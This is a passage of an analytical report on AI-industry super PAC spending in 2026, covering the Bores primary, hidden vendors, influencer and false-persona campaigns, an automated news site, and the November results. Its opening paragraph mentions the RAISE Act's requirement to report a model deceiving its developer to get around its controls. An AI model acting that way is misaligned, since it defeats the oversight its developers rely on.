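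The final law is demanding in a few places. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, every three months or on another schedule the state agrees to. They must also help pay for the new state office that supervises them. The incidents they must report include a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

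### Why the network chose Bores

The network announced its campaign against Bores in November 2025, while Hochul was still deciding what to do with the bill. She signed the weakened version less than two weeks after the network raised its promised spending to at least $10 million. No public evidence links the super PAC's threats to her demands for a weaker bill, though the timing looks suspicious. She had other reasons to want one, including the president's open hostility to state AI laws and the companies' own lobbying campaign. In their press release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the bill's sponsors complained of "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" and presented the signing as a victory over them.

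The ads' main purpose can't have been to stop the RAISE Act. Think Big spent $118,350 against Bores in 2025 and the rest, about 98 percent of its total, after Hochul had signed the deal. By July the network was saying it supported the resulting law.

That leaves two more plausible aims. One was to keep Bores out of Congress, where he had promised to pursue AI regulation. The network said it favored regulation by Congress, but it had good reason to expect Bores to write a stricter federal law than it wanted. The other, which the network's critics emphasized, was to make an example of him. Bores warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, Associated Press).

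### The field and the attack ads

New York's 12th District includes the Upper East Side, the Upper West Side and Midtown Manhattan. It is one of the richest and best-educated districts in the country. It is also one of the most Democratic, so the June 23 primary would effectively choose its next member of Congress. Eight candidates were on the ballot, and four had a realistic chance of winning for at least part of the race.

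Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, had the closest ties to the city's Democratic leaders. He had worked for Nadler, who endorsed him, and had been Mayor Michael Bloomberg's chief lobbyist in Albany and Hochul's policy director. Like Bores, he had also worked in the technology industry, spending three years at Sidewalk Labs, a city-planning company owned by Google's parent. Jack Schlossberg, a political commentator and grandson of President John F. Kennedy, led most of the early polls. George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican, was well known as a critic of Trump.

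Think Big's ads attacked Bores for his years at Palantir, which sells software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency responsible for Trump's deportations. This made tactical sense because a link to ICE could only hurt him with Manhattan Democrats, whereas ads about his support for regulating AI companies might have won him votes.

Bores's past job at Palantir was fair for an opponent to raise, since he was campaigning against ICE. He had led some of the company's work for the US government, including a project to help the Justice Department investigate pharmacies that overprescribed opioids. He says he left in 2019 because he disagreed with Palantir's decision to renew its ICE contract. Bloomberg News later reported conflicting accounts of his departure, which Bores disputed.

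But the network had similar ties of its own. One of its donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir, although his money went to the network's Republican super PAC and did not pay for the ads against Bores. Greg Brockman, a major Trump donor, did help fund Think Big, so his money helped pay for ads that attacked Bores for a connection to Trump's immigration policy.

### How Bores used the attacks

Bores made the attacks part of his campaign from the start. Four days after the network's announcement, Wired reported in a headline that he thought it had backfired. His opponents had given him a simple story about a local legislator and a $100 million fund, which reached people far outside Manhattan. As of February 2026, 12 percent of his contributions had come from inside the district, and most had come from outside New York City.

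By June 3, Bores's campaign had raised $3.65 million, about $1 million more than Lasher's but less than Schlossberg's $3.92 million and Conway's $6.65 million. The attacks therefore did not give his campaign an unusual amount of money to spend directly, but they brought him much more through outside groups. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* says the ads against Bores prompted groups linked to Anthropic to step in, including Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC.

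A week before the vote, Bores argued in an article summarized on The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026) page that the result would send a message about AI to every other politician. According to the article's headline, Silicon Valley "is spending $10 million" against him. The network had promised to spend that much but never did.

### Counting the money

Published totals for spending on the race range from about $21 million to over $40 million, mostly because they count different groups. The totals also grew quickly in June.

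| Date | Against Bores | Supporting Bores |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | $118,350 | No comparable count |
| About June 6, 2026 | About $5.5 million | $6.5 million |
| June 17, 2026 | $7.6 million | Over $10 million, plus $3.5 million pledged |
| Final | $8.2 million | About $19 million |

The early June figures come from The New York Times, which counted about $12 million in all, including $6.5 million from four super PACs helping Bores or attacking his opponents. The June 17 figures are from Brown and colleagues. The $3.5 million was a pledge from Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who had invested in Anthropic. The two sides had spent similar amounts by the start of June, and the groups supporting Bores spent about two-thirds of their money in the last two and a half weeks.

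Sources disagree on Public First's share. Sataua puts it at about $15 million. Sledge counts $21.3 million for both networks, which leaves about $13.1 million for Public First after subtracting Think Big's $8.2 million. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* also gives roughly $13 million, so this is probably the right figure for the network itself.

The $15 million figure probably includes some of Bores's other supporters. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* counts $19.26 million from groups backing him, or almost $15.8 million without the $3.5 million that Larsen pledged. Some of the difference from Public First's $13.1 million could have come from smaller groups such as DREAM NYC, whose only disclosed donor was an Anthropic employee. A reporter might easily have included such a group in Public First's total. Late filings are a less likely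 explanation, because Sledge's lower figure dates from the end of October, four months after the primary.

The following table puts the main totals together.

| Outside spending in the primary | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Think Big, against Bores | 8.2 |
| Public First's network, for Bores | 13.1 |
| *The two AI networks* | *21.3* |
| Larsen and other groups, for Bores | About 6.1 |
| *All spending for and against Bores* | *About 27.4* |
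| Michael Bloomberg's money, for Lasher | 10 |
| Everything else | About 2 to 3 |
| *All outside spending* | *About 40* |

Shortly after the primary, Gothamist reported more than $39 million in outside spending, based on FEC records, including Bloomberg's $10 million. Sataua later put the total at more than $40 million, which made the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle. The "everything else" line is these totals minus the other groups' spending.

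The $27 million came from people who run, work for or invest in AI companies, and from donors whose names Public First's nonprofit doesn't publish. Fortune wrote that "two AI companies" had spent the money, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have paid for any of it.

### The vote

Lasher won by 4,303 votes.

| Candidate | Votes | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9 |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9 |
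| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9 |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2 |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1 |
| Others and write-ins | 2,187 | 2.0 |

Think Big spent about $76 for every ballot cast in the primary, and the groups supporting Bores spent over $500 for every vote he received.

Lasher won easily on the Upper West Side, where he lives, and did better than expected on the Upper East Side, which includes Bores's Assembly district. Bores did best in younger neighborhoods such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

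### Did the ads beat Bores?

Bores would have won if about 2,200 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead. A seven-month campaign costing $8.2 million could easily have dissuaded that many people from voting for him. His weakness on the Upper East Side, where voters already knew him, might be a sign that the attacks worked.

The polls give that explanation only limited support, and they vary widely. Two polls with overlapping dates at the end of February put Bores at 20 percent and 11 percent.

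| Percent | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen Cooperman, February 4–9 | 9 | 8 | 23 | 16 | 33 |
| Public Policy Polling, February 26–27 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 13 | 30 |
| GQR, February 25–March 2 | 11 | 11 | 25 | 16 | 33 |
| Hart Research, March 9–13 | 19 | 14 | 22 | 10 | 31 |
| Honan Strategy Group, April 16–22 | 19 | 28 | 20 | 9 | 23 |
| Hart Research, May 6–9 | 21 | 20 | 17 | 10 | 28 |
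| Emerson College, May 16–17 | 20 | 22 | 11 | 10 | 32 |

It is safer to compare polls from the same firm. In Hart Research's polls, Bores rose two points between March and May, and Lasher rose six. GQR's second poll, taken from May 12 to 14, had Bores at 26 percent and Lasher at 23. Both had more than doubled their support since GQR's first poll, though the two polls may have treated undecided voters differently. Neither firm found that Bores lost support while the attack ads ran, but the polls can't rule out that he would have risen faster without them.

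Bores also had more money behind him than against him by the end. The groups supporting him spent roughly $13 million of their $19 million after the first week of June, while Think Big added less than $3 million in that time. Between Emerson's poll and the primary, Bores gained about 15 points and Lasher about 17. If advertising alone had decided the race, Bores should have pulled ahead. Bloomberg's $10 million for Lasher, which had no evident connection to AI, helps explain why Bores didn't.

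Lasher also had advantages that no AI group paid for. Nadler, Hochul and many of Manhattan's elected officials endorsed him. Bores had the support of the state AFL-CIO, the city teachers' union and former congresswoman Carolyn Maloney, who had represented the East Side for decades, but these endorsements probably carried less weight than that of Nadler, the retiring congressman. An article published before the vote, *Ai super pacs alex bores new york 12th district* (2026), listed Lasher's political connections and Bloomberg's money among the factors that made the race more than a contest between AI super PACs. It also noted that Mayor Zohran Mamdani had endorsed nobody, which left Bores without the backing of the city's most prominent progressive.

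The attacks may have made Bores a stronger candidate. He was far behind the leaders when the network chose him, and *The $27 million Al proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) says his popularity "surged" afterward. The article calls the contest a draw, which is too generous to Public First, since it spent $13 million trying to elect Bores and failed. But the network's campaign plausibly both lifted him into second place and helped keep him from winning. We can't tell which effect was larger without knowing how he would have done if the network had ignored him, in which case much of the $19 million would probably never have come in.

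### Did AI safety lose with him?

The result was poor evidence that voters had rejected AI regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and Stan (2026) noted in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Lasher, like Bores, campaigned on AI safety. Together, Lasher and Bores won almost 74 percent of the vote. Few voters would have chosen between them based on the RAISE Act, since both had supported it.

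For the same reason, the race did not show that campaigning on AI safety wins elections. NOTUS noted that Bores had tried to use public anger at AI to win over a very wealthy district, and he lost to a candidate who focused less on the issue. The fight did make AI and its companies a bigger subject in the campaign. The candidates argued heatedly about technology companies at their June 4 debate, which ABC News covered in *Democrats spar over big tech during debate for coveted congressional district* (2026). However, Lasher supported regulation before the attack ads ran, so his support was not a result of them.

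In Congress, Bores and Lasher might differ less in how they vote than in what they work on. Bores had written AI legislation, understood the technology and would have arrived with a national reputation on the subject. Lasher has said that his first priority is to oppose the Trump administration. The network may therefore have kept a determined sponsor of AI bills out of the House without changing how the district's representative votes on them. That would be a gain for the network, but a small one for $8.2 million. Lasher also has no obvious obligation to the network. Greg Casar, who had urged other Democrats to reject its support, endorsed Lasher in the general election.

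### Did other legislators take the warning?

New York's legislature continued to pass technology regulations while the ads were running. On June 4, less than three weeks before the primary, it passed a one-year moratorium on new data centers that Bores had co-sponsored. It also passed a bill he co-sponsored to require screening for dangerous pathogens when companies make synthetic genes. The moratorium went further than anything in the RAISE Act because it would stop companies from building, rather than require them to publish documents. Illinois legislators also passed their frontier AI bill, SB 315.

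These votes are better evidence than politicians' statements, because each gave the industry a reason to retaliate, but they aren't conclusive. Most state legislators aren't about to run for Congress, where Leading the Future concentrated its spending, and many hold safe seats. Voting for a popular bill with dozens of colleagues is also less risky than being its main author, as Bores was. Ambitious legislators thinking of writing the next RAISE Act were the most likely to be frightened, and any who dropped the idea had no reason to announce it.

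Bores's defeat showed that a legislator who sponsored AI regulation could attract millions of dollars in attack ads, but also more than twice as much in support. Other sponsors could not count on that support, because Public First could not spend $13 million on every candidate who needed it. Leading the Future could not easily repeat its campaign either, and Bores remained the only candidate it opposed in the primaries.

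## Shell companies, paid influencers and false accounts

Think Big's reports to the FEC show how much it spent on ads against Alex Bores, but not who made the ads. Up to the spring of 2026, the reports list one company, Lantern Production Consultants, as the recipient of all of Think Big's independent expenditures. American Mission's reports list only Summit Ridge Media Group. In 2026, watchdog groups and reporters investigated these payments, along with paid influencer videos, false accounts on X and an automated news site.

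### The Delaware companies

Campaign Legal Center (2026) described the payments in a complaint filed with the FEC on May 5. Both companies had been registered in Delaware on a single day, shortly before the super PACs began buying ads.

| | Lantern Production Consultants | Summit Ridge Media Group |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC that paid it | Think Big | American Mission |
| Registered | October 30, 2025 | October 30, 2025 |
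| Address | Mailbox rental shop in Sparks, Nevada | Mail center in Reno, Nevada |
| Payments reported by late April 2026 | $6.5 million | $4.1 million |
| Share of the super PAC's spending | 96.8 percent | 94.4 percent |
| Services listed | Polling, research, ads, direct mail, texting, consulting | Ads, texting, consulting, website services |

Neither company had a website or any known client outside the network. American Mission Florida, the committee behind the network's ads for Byron Donalds, also paid Summit Ridge for everything except its banking.

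American Mission was still using Summit Ridge in July, when a report to the FEC listed $48,951.63 for text messages in Wyoming. By early December, the two super PACs' independent expenditures had reached about $35 million. If both kept buying all their ads through the two companies, those companies had received more than $30 million by then.

The public can still see who gave the money, which candidates it was spent to support or oppose, and the general purpose of each payment, but not which firms wrote the ads, ran the polls or sent the texts, or how much each firm earned. Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who lead the network, both have consulting firms. There is no evidence that either firm got work through Lantern or Summit Ridge, but the reports wouldn't show it if one had. Hiding vendors also makes illegal coordination harder to detect, since a consultant who works for both a campaign and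 a super PAC can pass on the campaign's plans.

The Tech Oversight Project (2026) similarly accuses the parent super PAC of hiding its communications and strategy consultants behind Prusik Partners, the company that received most of its overhead spending in 2025. Campaign Legal Center's complaint covers only Think Big and American Mission.

### What the FEC requires

A political committee must name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose of each payment. It usually doesn't have to say whom those people or companies pay in turn. If an ad agency hires a film crew, for example, the committee can list only the agency. The FEC allowed this in a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign. The campaign's media firm was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients.

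Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge fail this test. Its best evidence is that it could find no clients outside the network. The evidence that the companies aren't really separate from the super PACs is more circumstantial: the shared registration date, the rented mailboxes and a range of services that one new firm would rarely provide. Campaign Legal Center concedes in its complaint that public records don't show whether either company has officers or employees.

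The FEC has acted against committees that used a vendor to hide payments. In 2002 it settled with Woody Jenkins, a Louisiana Senate candidate who had paid for phone calls through a media firm to hide a connection to the white supremacist David Duke. In 2017 it settled with Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign, which had used a vendor to pay an Iowa state senator for supporting her. In both cases the FEC knew who had ended up with the money. Campaign Legal Center doesn't know who ended up with the AI money and wants the FEC to find out.

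A more recent case favors the network. In 2022, three commissioners voted to dismiss a complaint about payments by Trump's former campaign committee. They said a committee must name the final recipient only when the company in between is "merely a conduit". Campaign Legal Center had petitioned the FEC to expand the reporting rule, and the commissioners also took this as a sign that the law was uncertain. The center was still challenging the dismissal in court when it filed its complaint about the AI super PACs. If the commissioners' view prevails, the network could argue that Lantern and Summit Ridge are general contractors that choose and supervise other firms.

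Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* calls the arrangement illegal more bluntly than the complaint does, though this is the center's opinion, not a ruling. The article suggests that vendors may have wanted to avoid criticism for working against AI regulation, or pressure from politicians who expect consultants to serve only one party. The center has made similar accusations against Lead Left PAC, which spends in Democratic primaries, and Brandon Herrera, a congressional candidate in Texas, so the alleged practice isn't unique to the AI industry.

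The complaint also counts the $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders twice, but this doesn't affect its allegations about the vendors. The network does not appear to have responded to it publicly.

When 2026 began, the FEC couldn't open an investigation, because doing so takes four votes and it had been short of four members since the spring of 2025. New appointments might not help, because no party may hold more than three of the six seats and commissioners often split along party lines. ABC News' *A new mystery firm enters Trump's orbit* reported in 2024 that such splits had blocked almost 30 investigations of Trump's campaign that the agency's lawyers had recommended. The FEC also keeps complaints confidential until it closes them, so outsiders can't easily tell whether this one has progressed.

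### The influencer campaign

Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, paid for less visible advertising through influencers. In May 2026, Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video spreading the group's message about China. Lorenz found out because one of the agencies, SM4, tried to recruit her, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

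An SM4 employee told Lorenz that the goal was to shift public debate by presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. The campaign encouraged influencers to discuss risks to jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. The campaign had started with lifestyle influencers, who promoted American AI and innovation more generally.

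Viewers would probably trust the network's argument about China more if an influencer presented it as a personal opinion than if it appeared in an industry ad. At $5,000 each, 200 influencer videos would cost $1 million, about an eighth of what Think Big spent against Bores. Build American AI doesn't have to disclose how many it bought.

Influencers who didn't disclose the payment probably wouldn't have broken election law. The FEC requires a nonprofit's online posts to say who paid for them mainly when they ask for votes for or against a candidate, or for contributions. The Federal Trade Commission expects influencers to disclose payments for endorsing a product, but its guidance concerns commercial advertising. It would cover a video praising a company's chatbot much more clearly than one warning about China.

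SM4 also said that it reported directly to Vlasto, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Vlasto co-leads the super PAC, while Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesperson, told Transformer that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made all decisions about candidates, policy and operations. Hunt meant to show that OpenAI had no control, but his statement fits SM4's account of Vlasto's role.

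Leamer had given a different impression in text messages to Transformer on May 3. He said that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later said that "the corporate funders all have a say", but that they dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. Hunt denied that any group in the network had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it. Leamer may have meant Greg Brockman, whose money could have reached the nonprofit through Leading the Future, but the public can't check because the nonprofit's donors are secret.

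### "Jonathan Doomer"

On June 1, 2026, OpenAI distanced itself from Leading the Future in a post and said that groups advocating on AI should avoid astroturfing (faking grassroots support). That month, Lorenz and The Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of OpenAI, linked Build American AI to anonymous X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides of the AI debate. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who worry about AI, while another, "Jonathan Doomer", posed as one of them.

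The Jonathan Doomer account predicted an AI apocalypse in less than 12 months, called AI's supporters "assimilated" and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage their data centers. It replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". That post appeared two weeks before an attack on property belonging to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. There is no evidence that the post influenced the attacker. But people connected with the network had blamed inflammatory language from AI's critics for attacks on Altman's property, and Obsolete points out that this account had been using the same kind of language.

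Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several of the accounts but said they were not a "core part" of its strategy, so they could still have been a small part of it. The admission leaves little doubt that those accounts were linked to the group, but it does not show whether Leamer, Vlasto or Moffatt approved the posts or knew about them.

Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* says that the accounts also attacked lawmakers and used pictures of people with Down syndrome to mock the industry's critics. It says that almost all the people who spread the posts were either OpenAI executive Jason Kwon or people connected to Leading the Future, including Vlasto. If so, Vlasto had seen some of the content, but he may not have known who was writing it. The headline overstates what investigators found. Build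 American AI had hired the vendor, but no published evidence shows that the super PAC ordered the rifle post, which hinted at violence without calling for a particular attack.

Running a false persona is deceptive but generally isn't an election offense. The rules on independent expenditures wouldn't apply to Jonathan Doomer's known posts, because they were about AI and the people who build it.

Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project also found automated accounts with sexualized profiles boosting posts from groups the network supported. This is much weaker evidence because anyone could have set up the bots.

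### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode received an interview request about an AI bill in Tennessee. The sender, "Michael Chen", said he was a reporter for a news site called The Wire by Acutus and offered to interview him only in writing. Calvin forwarded the email to Johnston, who could not find a reporter by that name.

*The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Johnston, 2026) showed that the site was largely automated. It had published 94 articles since December 29, 2025, without naming a writer or editor. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified 69 percent of the articles as fully AI-generated and only three articles as written by people. Such detectors can be wrong, but the site's code also suggested automation, with a "Generate Story Draft" button and a field for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask.

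The site had also left its editing records open to the public. For a typical article, all the corrections took 44 seconds, and someone clicked to publish it 10 seconds later. The automated reviewer had marked 42 of the articles as needing revision, but the site published them anyway. At least one person answered the site's questions in good faith. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, wrote that he had been pleased to talk to a group of "independent journalists".

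One article attacked John Sherman, an AI safety campaigner, over comments on his podcast about people burning down data centers. The site reported that it had asked the clients of his unrelated consulting business whether they would keep working with him.

Johnston had less evidence about who was behind the site. He found only four posts on X that linked to it. Patrick Hynes, who runs the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, wrote or shared two of them. Acutus had quoted Hynes in one article, and its coverage often matched the interests of Novus's clients. This evidence makes it plausible that Novus operated the site but doesn't prove it.

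The connection to Leading the Future was even weaker. Novus listed Targeted Victory, Moffatt's firm, as a client, and the AI articles repeated the network's arguments. But Targeted Victory has many clients, and only about 15 percent of the site's articles were about AI. Others supported drug companies, real estate groups and Republican Senate candidates. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called the evidence "not a smoking gun". Johnston wrote in the article that the super PAC "may be using" the site, but according to the headline, the super PAC appeared to be funding it.

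The network's reply gave better evidence of a link to Acutus than the investigation had. It said "our organization does not use" the platform, but that a vendor seemed to have used it "without our knowledge" and that the network had ended the vendor's contract. It didn't say what the vendor had used Acutus for. The claim that the network's leaders knew remains an allegation, which they deny. Johnston also suggested that the site might run on OpenAI's models, in breach of the company's ban on using them for political campaigning, but gave no evidence of which model it used.

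By August the site had published nothing new since Johnston's story, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). The network didn't name the vendor it had dismissed, and public records may never identify that vendor. If the vendor was paid through Lantern or Summit Ridge, it wouldn't appear in the super PACs' reports. If Build American AI hired the vendor, the group's tax return might not name it either, because the return has to list only the five highest-paid contractors above $100,000. The return for 2026 isn't due until 2027.

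## The withdrawal from competitive races and the November 2026 results

The Leading the Future network spent about $27.4 million on congressional primaries, but only about $10 million on the general election. Axios had suggested in July that the AI groups' biggest spending might still be to come, because they had so much money left. The network stayed out of most of the close races that would decide control of Congress. The main exception was a Senate race in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican who lost.

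### A small and late campaign

By October 26, eight days before the vote, the network had spent $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million in cash. Sataua takes both figures from The Intercept's analysis of FEC data. After the election, WIRED put the final amount at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan. That agrees with the network's reported independent expenditures, which totaled $37.6 million by early December, or $10.2 million excluding the primaries.

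By mid-October, the network had spent $28.4 million on all its races for Congress, only about $1 million more than it had spent on the primaries.

| Period | Approximate spending on the general election |
|---|---|
| Up to mid-October | $1.0 million |
| Mid-October to October 26 | $6.4 million |
| After October 26 | $2.8 million |
| Total | $10.2 million |

These totals come from different counts, so the amounts could be off by several hundred thousand dollars. But they show that the network spent very little in September and early October and then about $9 million in the last three weeks. Part of that late money came from Building the Future, the super PAC for supporters of data centers.

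The campaign against Alex Bores, on which the network spent $8.2 million, makes the drop in spending after June look larger than it was. The network spent about $19 million on the other primaries, roughly twice as much as on the general election.

Some drop was also likely from the start, because a group that mainly supports candidates in safe seats has little left to do once they win their primaries. But Fairshake used the same method in 2024 and still spent $40 million on the general election for Ohio's Senate seat. Leading the Future had enough cash in October to spend nearly that much on one race, but it didn't.

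### How The Intercept arrived at 5 percent

On October 29, Sledge reported in The Intercept that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The figure covers both Leading the Future's network and Public First's. The Intercept took the spending from FEC records and used independent race ratings to identify close contests.

The 5 percent is a share of everything the groups had spent on races, including the primaries. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and Leading the Future had spent another $7.4 million since. Five percent of that total is about $3 million, or somewhat more with Public First's general election spending.

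Because the primaries were so expensive, the percentage would have been low almost regardless of what the networks did in the fall. Even if Leading the Future had put its entire $7.4 million into close races, that would have been only 21 percent of what it had spent by then. The 5 percent figure is good evidence that the AI groups were little involved in the contests for control of Congress, but weaker evidence that they were avoiding risk, since Sledge also found that most of their primary money went to races whose outcome was in doubt.

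Sledge warned that there was still time for last-minute spending, and the network did spend almost $3 million more. In total, it spent about $5.1 million on two close general election races, the South Carolina Senate race and Florida's 25th District. That was 13 percent of all its spending on races.

It was also about half of the $10 million the network spent on the general election, which is hard to reconcile with WIRED's statement that the money went mostly to safe seats. WIRED may have counted South Carolina as safe. The state had last elected a Democratic senator in 1998, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, lists it among the states "long considered unwinnable" for Democrats. But Hashim and Sataua both call the race competitive.

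### Why the network held back

Sledge attributes the withdrawal to the industry's discovery of how unpopular AI was. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told The Intercept that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout" and how much people dislike AI systems that might take their jobs. According to The Prospect (2026), an NBC News poll found that 56 percent of respondents had a negative view of AI, and a Heatmap News poll found that Americans opposed data centers by 71 percent to 21. The Heatmap margin had grown by 49 points in a year, so opponents and supporters had previously been about equal in number. Leading the Future had therefore planned its campaign when data centers were much less unpopular.

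Public anger explains the network's choice of races better than it explains its total spending. The network's ads seldom mentioned AI, so the subject could hurt a candidate it backed only if someone else brought it up. In the general election, the other party had the money and a reason to do so. Such an attack could defeat a candidate in a close race but probably not in a safe seat, so a network worried about public anger would have kept its money in safe seats.

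Even if public anger drove the network out of close races, the network still promoted data centers, the most unpopular part of the industry, in a campaign it had begun in August.

Sledge also suggested that the New York primary might have "forced the industry to step away from the limelight". Bores told The Intercept that the spending in his race "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. Although Bores lost, the network never ran another attack campaign like the one against him. It continued to support candidates in the later primaries.

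Candidates may also have made clear that they didn't want the help. By October, a candidate who benefited from the network's money had to expect criticism from the groups behind the refusal pledge, and possibly attack ads from Guardrails Alliance. A super PAC can advertise without a candidate's permission, but it would waste its money if the ads made a friendly candidate lose or if the winner resented them. The best-known case of reluctance, Val Hoyle's in Oregon, is weak evidence for this explanation because it arose in a primary and her office soon softened its statement.

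The network may have been saving its money, though that doesn't explain why it waited until mid-October and then spent $9 million in three weeks. It ended the election with just over $20 million, Stan reports, and Build American AI had said in August that it had about $50 million. Both state legislatures and Congress were likely to debate AI bills in 2027. Unspent money also has some value because legislators who know about it may worry about the next election.

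The network also had reason to avoid close races because it needed votes from both parties for a federal AI law and had no obvious interest in which of them held the majority. Helping one party win a close seat would anger the other. Safe seats carried less of this risk because they didn't affect the balance of power. The network clearly departed from this caution in South Carolina.

### Altman's remark and the loss of confidence

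In an interview with Politico in early October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the AI industry's spending on midterm candidates was clearly not working. According to ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), a Russian translation of the interview, Altman understood why people felt so negative about AI and didn't expect political money to change their minds. He thought the industry had to solve the problems that worried people, and that many in it had failed to grasp this. He also distanced himself from the Silicon Valley investors who were spending heavily to block strict rules, including through Leading the Future.

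His comment came within days of the news that Greg Brockman would not give the network a second $25 million. Together they suggest that OpenAI's leaders had lost faith in the project, or at least no longer wanted to be associated with it. Altman had practical reasons to say so in public. OpenAI's staff had objected to Brockman's donations, and the company's lobbyists were increasingly supporting new safety requirements, as Anthropic's were.

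Altman also judged the money by whether it improved AI's reputation, but most of it was meant to elect members of Congress who favored light regulation. The super PACs' ads could do that without making voters like AI more. His criticism applies better to Build American AI's policy ads and influencer videos, which did try to change opinions about the technology.

The loss of donors probably did not cause the network's quiet start to the fall. The network already had the cash, and it spent most of its general election money after Brockman, Conway and Altman had all distanced themselves from it. Their withdrawal could matter more for the 2028 elections, which will require new money.

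The network's preference for safe seats explains much of the drop after the primaries, and public anger gave it a good reason to stay out of close races, but no single explanation accounts for the whole pattern. The evidence for the other explanations is mostly circumstantial, and none of them explains why the network made such a large exception for South Carolina.

### The $4.8 million in South Carolina

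American Mission and Building the Future spent $4,801,981 supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Sataua calls this the AI industry's biggest bet on a competitive general election race. The amount was five times what the network had spent on any Republican in the congressional primaries covered above.

Sources differ on whether Leading the Future's network spent all of that money. Sataua names only Think Big and American Mission as the network's spending groups and calls Building the Future "a pro-data center super PAC", without saying who runs it. Stan links both groups that supported Graham to the network. Stan is right, so the full $4.8 million counts as the network's spending. Building the Future launched as part of Build American AI's data center campaign, and Citation Needed's tracker includes it among the network's committees. Building the Future had spent only $2.51 million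 on all its races by December 1, so American Mission must have paid at least $2.3 million of the total.

Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, used the network's support against her by calling her "Data Center Darline", a nickname that was easy to understand without knowing anything about super PACs or preemption. Andrews won by 51.1 percent to 46.7. The network had avoided this danger elsewhere by choosing safe seats.

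The result doesn't show that the AI money caused Graham's defeat. Trump had won South Carolina by almost 18 points in 2024, so the margin moved about 22 points toward the Democrats in two years, and a nickname could hardly have caused most of that change. On the same night, Democrats also won Senate races in Kansas and Texas, where the network had no comparable campaign. The ads may have helped Graham a little, hurt a little, or done both, but $4.8 million wasn't enough to protect a Republican in a normally reliable state from a national swing of this size.

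### The other close races

Sataua lists four more competitive races in which one or both of the AI networks had supported a candidate. The percentages below are from November 4, before states certified their results.

| Race | Candidate with AI support | Group and amount | Result | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R) | American Mission and Building the Future, $4,801,981 | Lost, 46.7–51.1 | 4.4 |
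| Montana 1st | Aaron Flint (R) | American Mission, $590,428 | Lost, 45.7–51.5 | 5.8 |
| North Carolina 1st | Laurie Buckhout (R) | American Mission, about $500,000 in the primary | Lost, 46.8–50.1 | 3.3 |
| Florida 25th | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Think Big, $259,574 | Won, 51.5–46.4 | 5.1 |
| Florida 25th | Scott Singer (R) | Public First's Republican super PAC, $857,426 | Lost, 46.4–51.5 | 5.1 |
| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First's Republican super PAC, $274,485 | Won, 50.3–43.7 | 6.6 |

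Three of the four candidates Leading the Future backed in these races lost. Those three accounted for about 96 percent of its spending on the four. The share is high mainly because of South Carolina.

In Montana and North Carolina, the network spent money to help choose a nominee and then did little or nothing visible to get that nominee elected, so neither race is really an example of a failed general election campaign. The network's reported spending on Flint was no higher in November than in May, which suggests it gave him no further help after he won the primary. Its $500,000 for Buckhout was for her March primary.

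These defeats reduce the value of some of its primary victories. Buckhout lost to the incumbent, Don Davis, and Flint lost to Sam Forstag in a seat that had looked reliably Republican. The network's strategy depended on safe seats staying safe, and the Democratic victory was large enough to make some of its choices look much riskier in November than in the spring.

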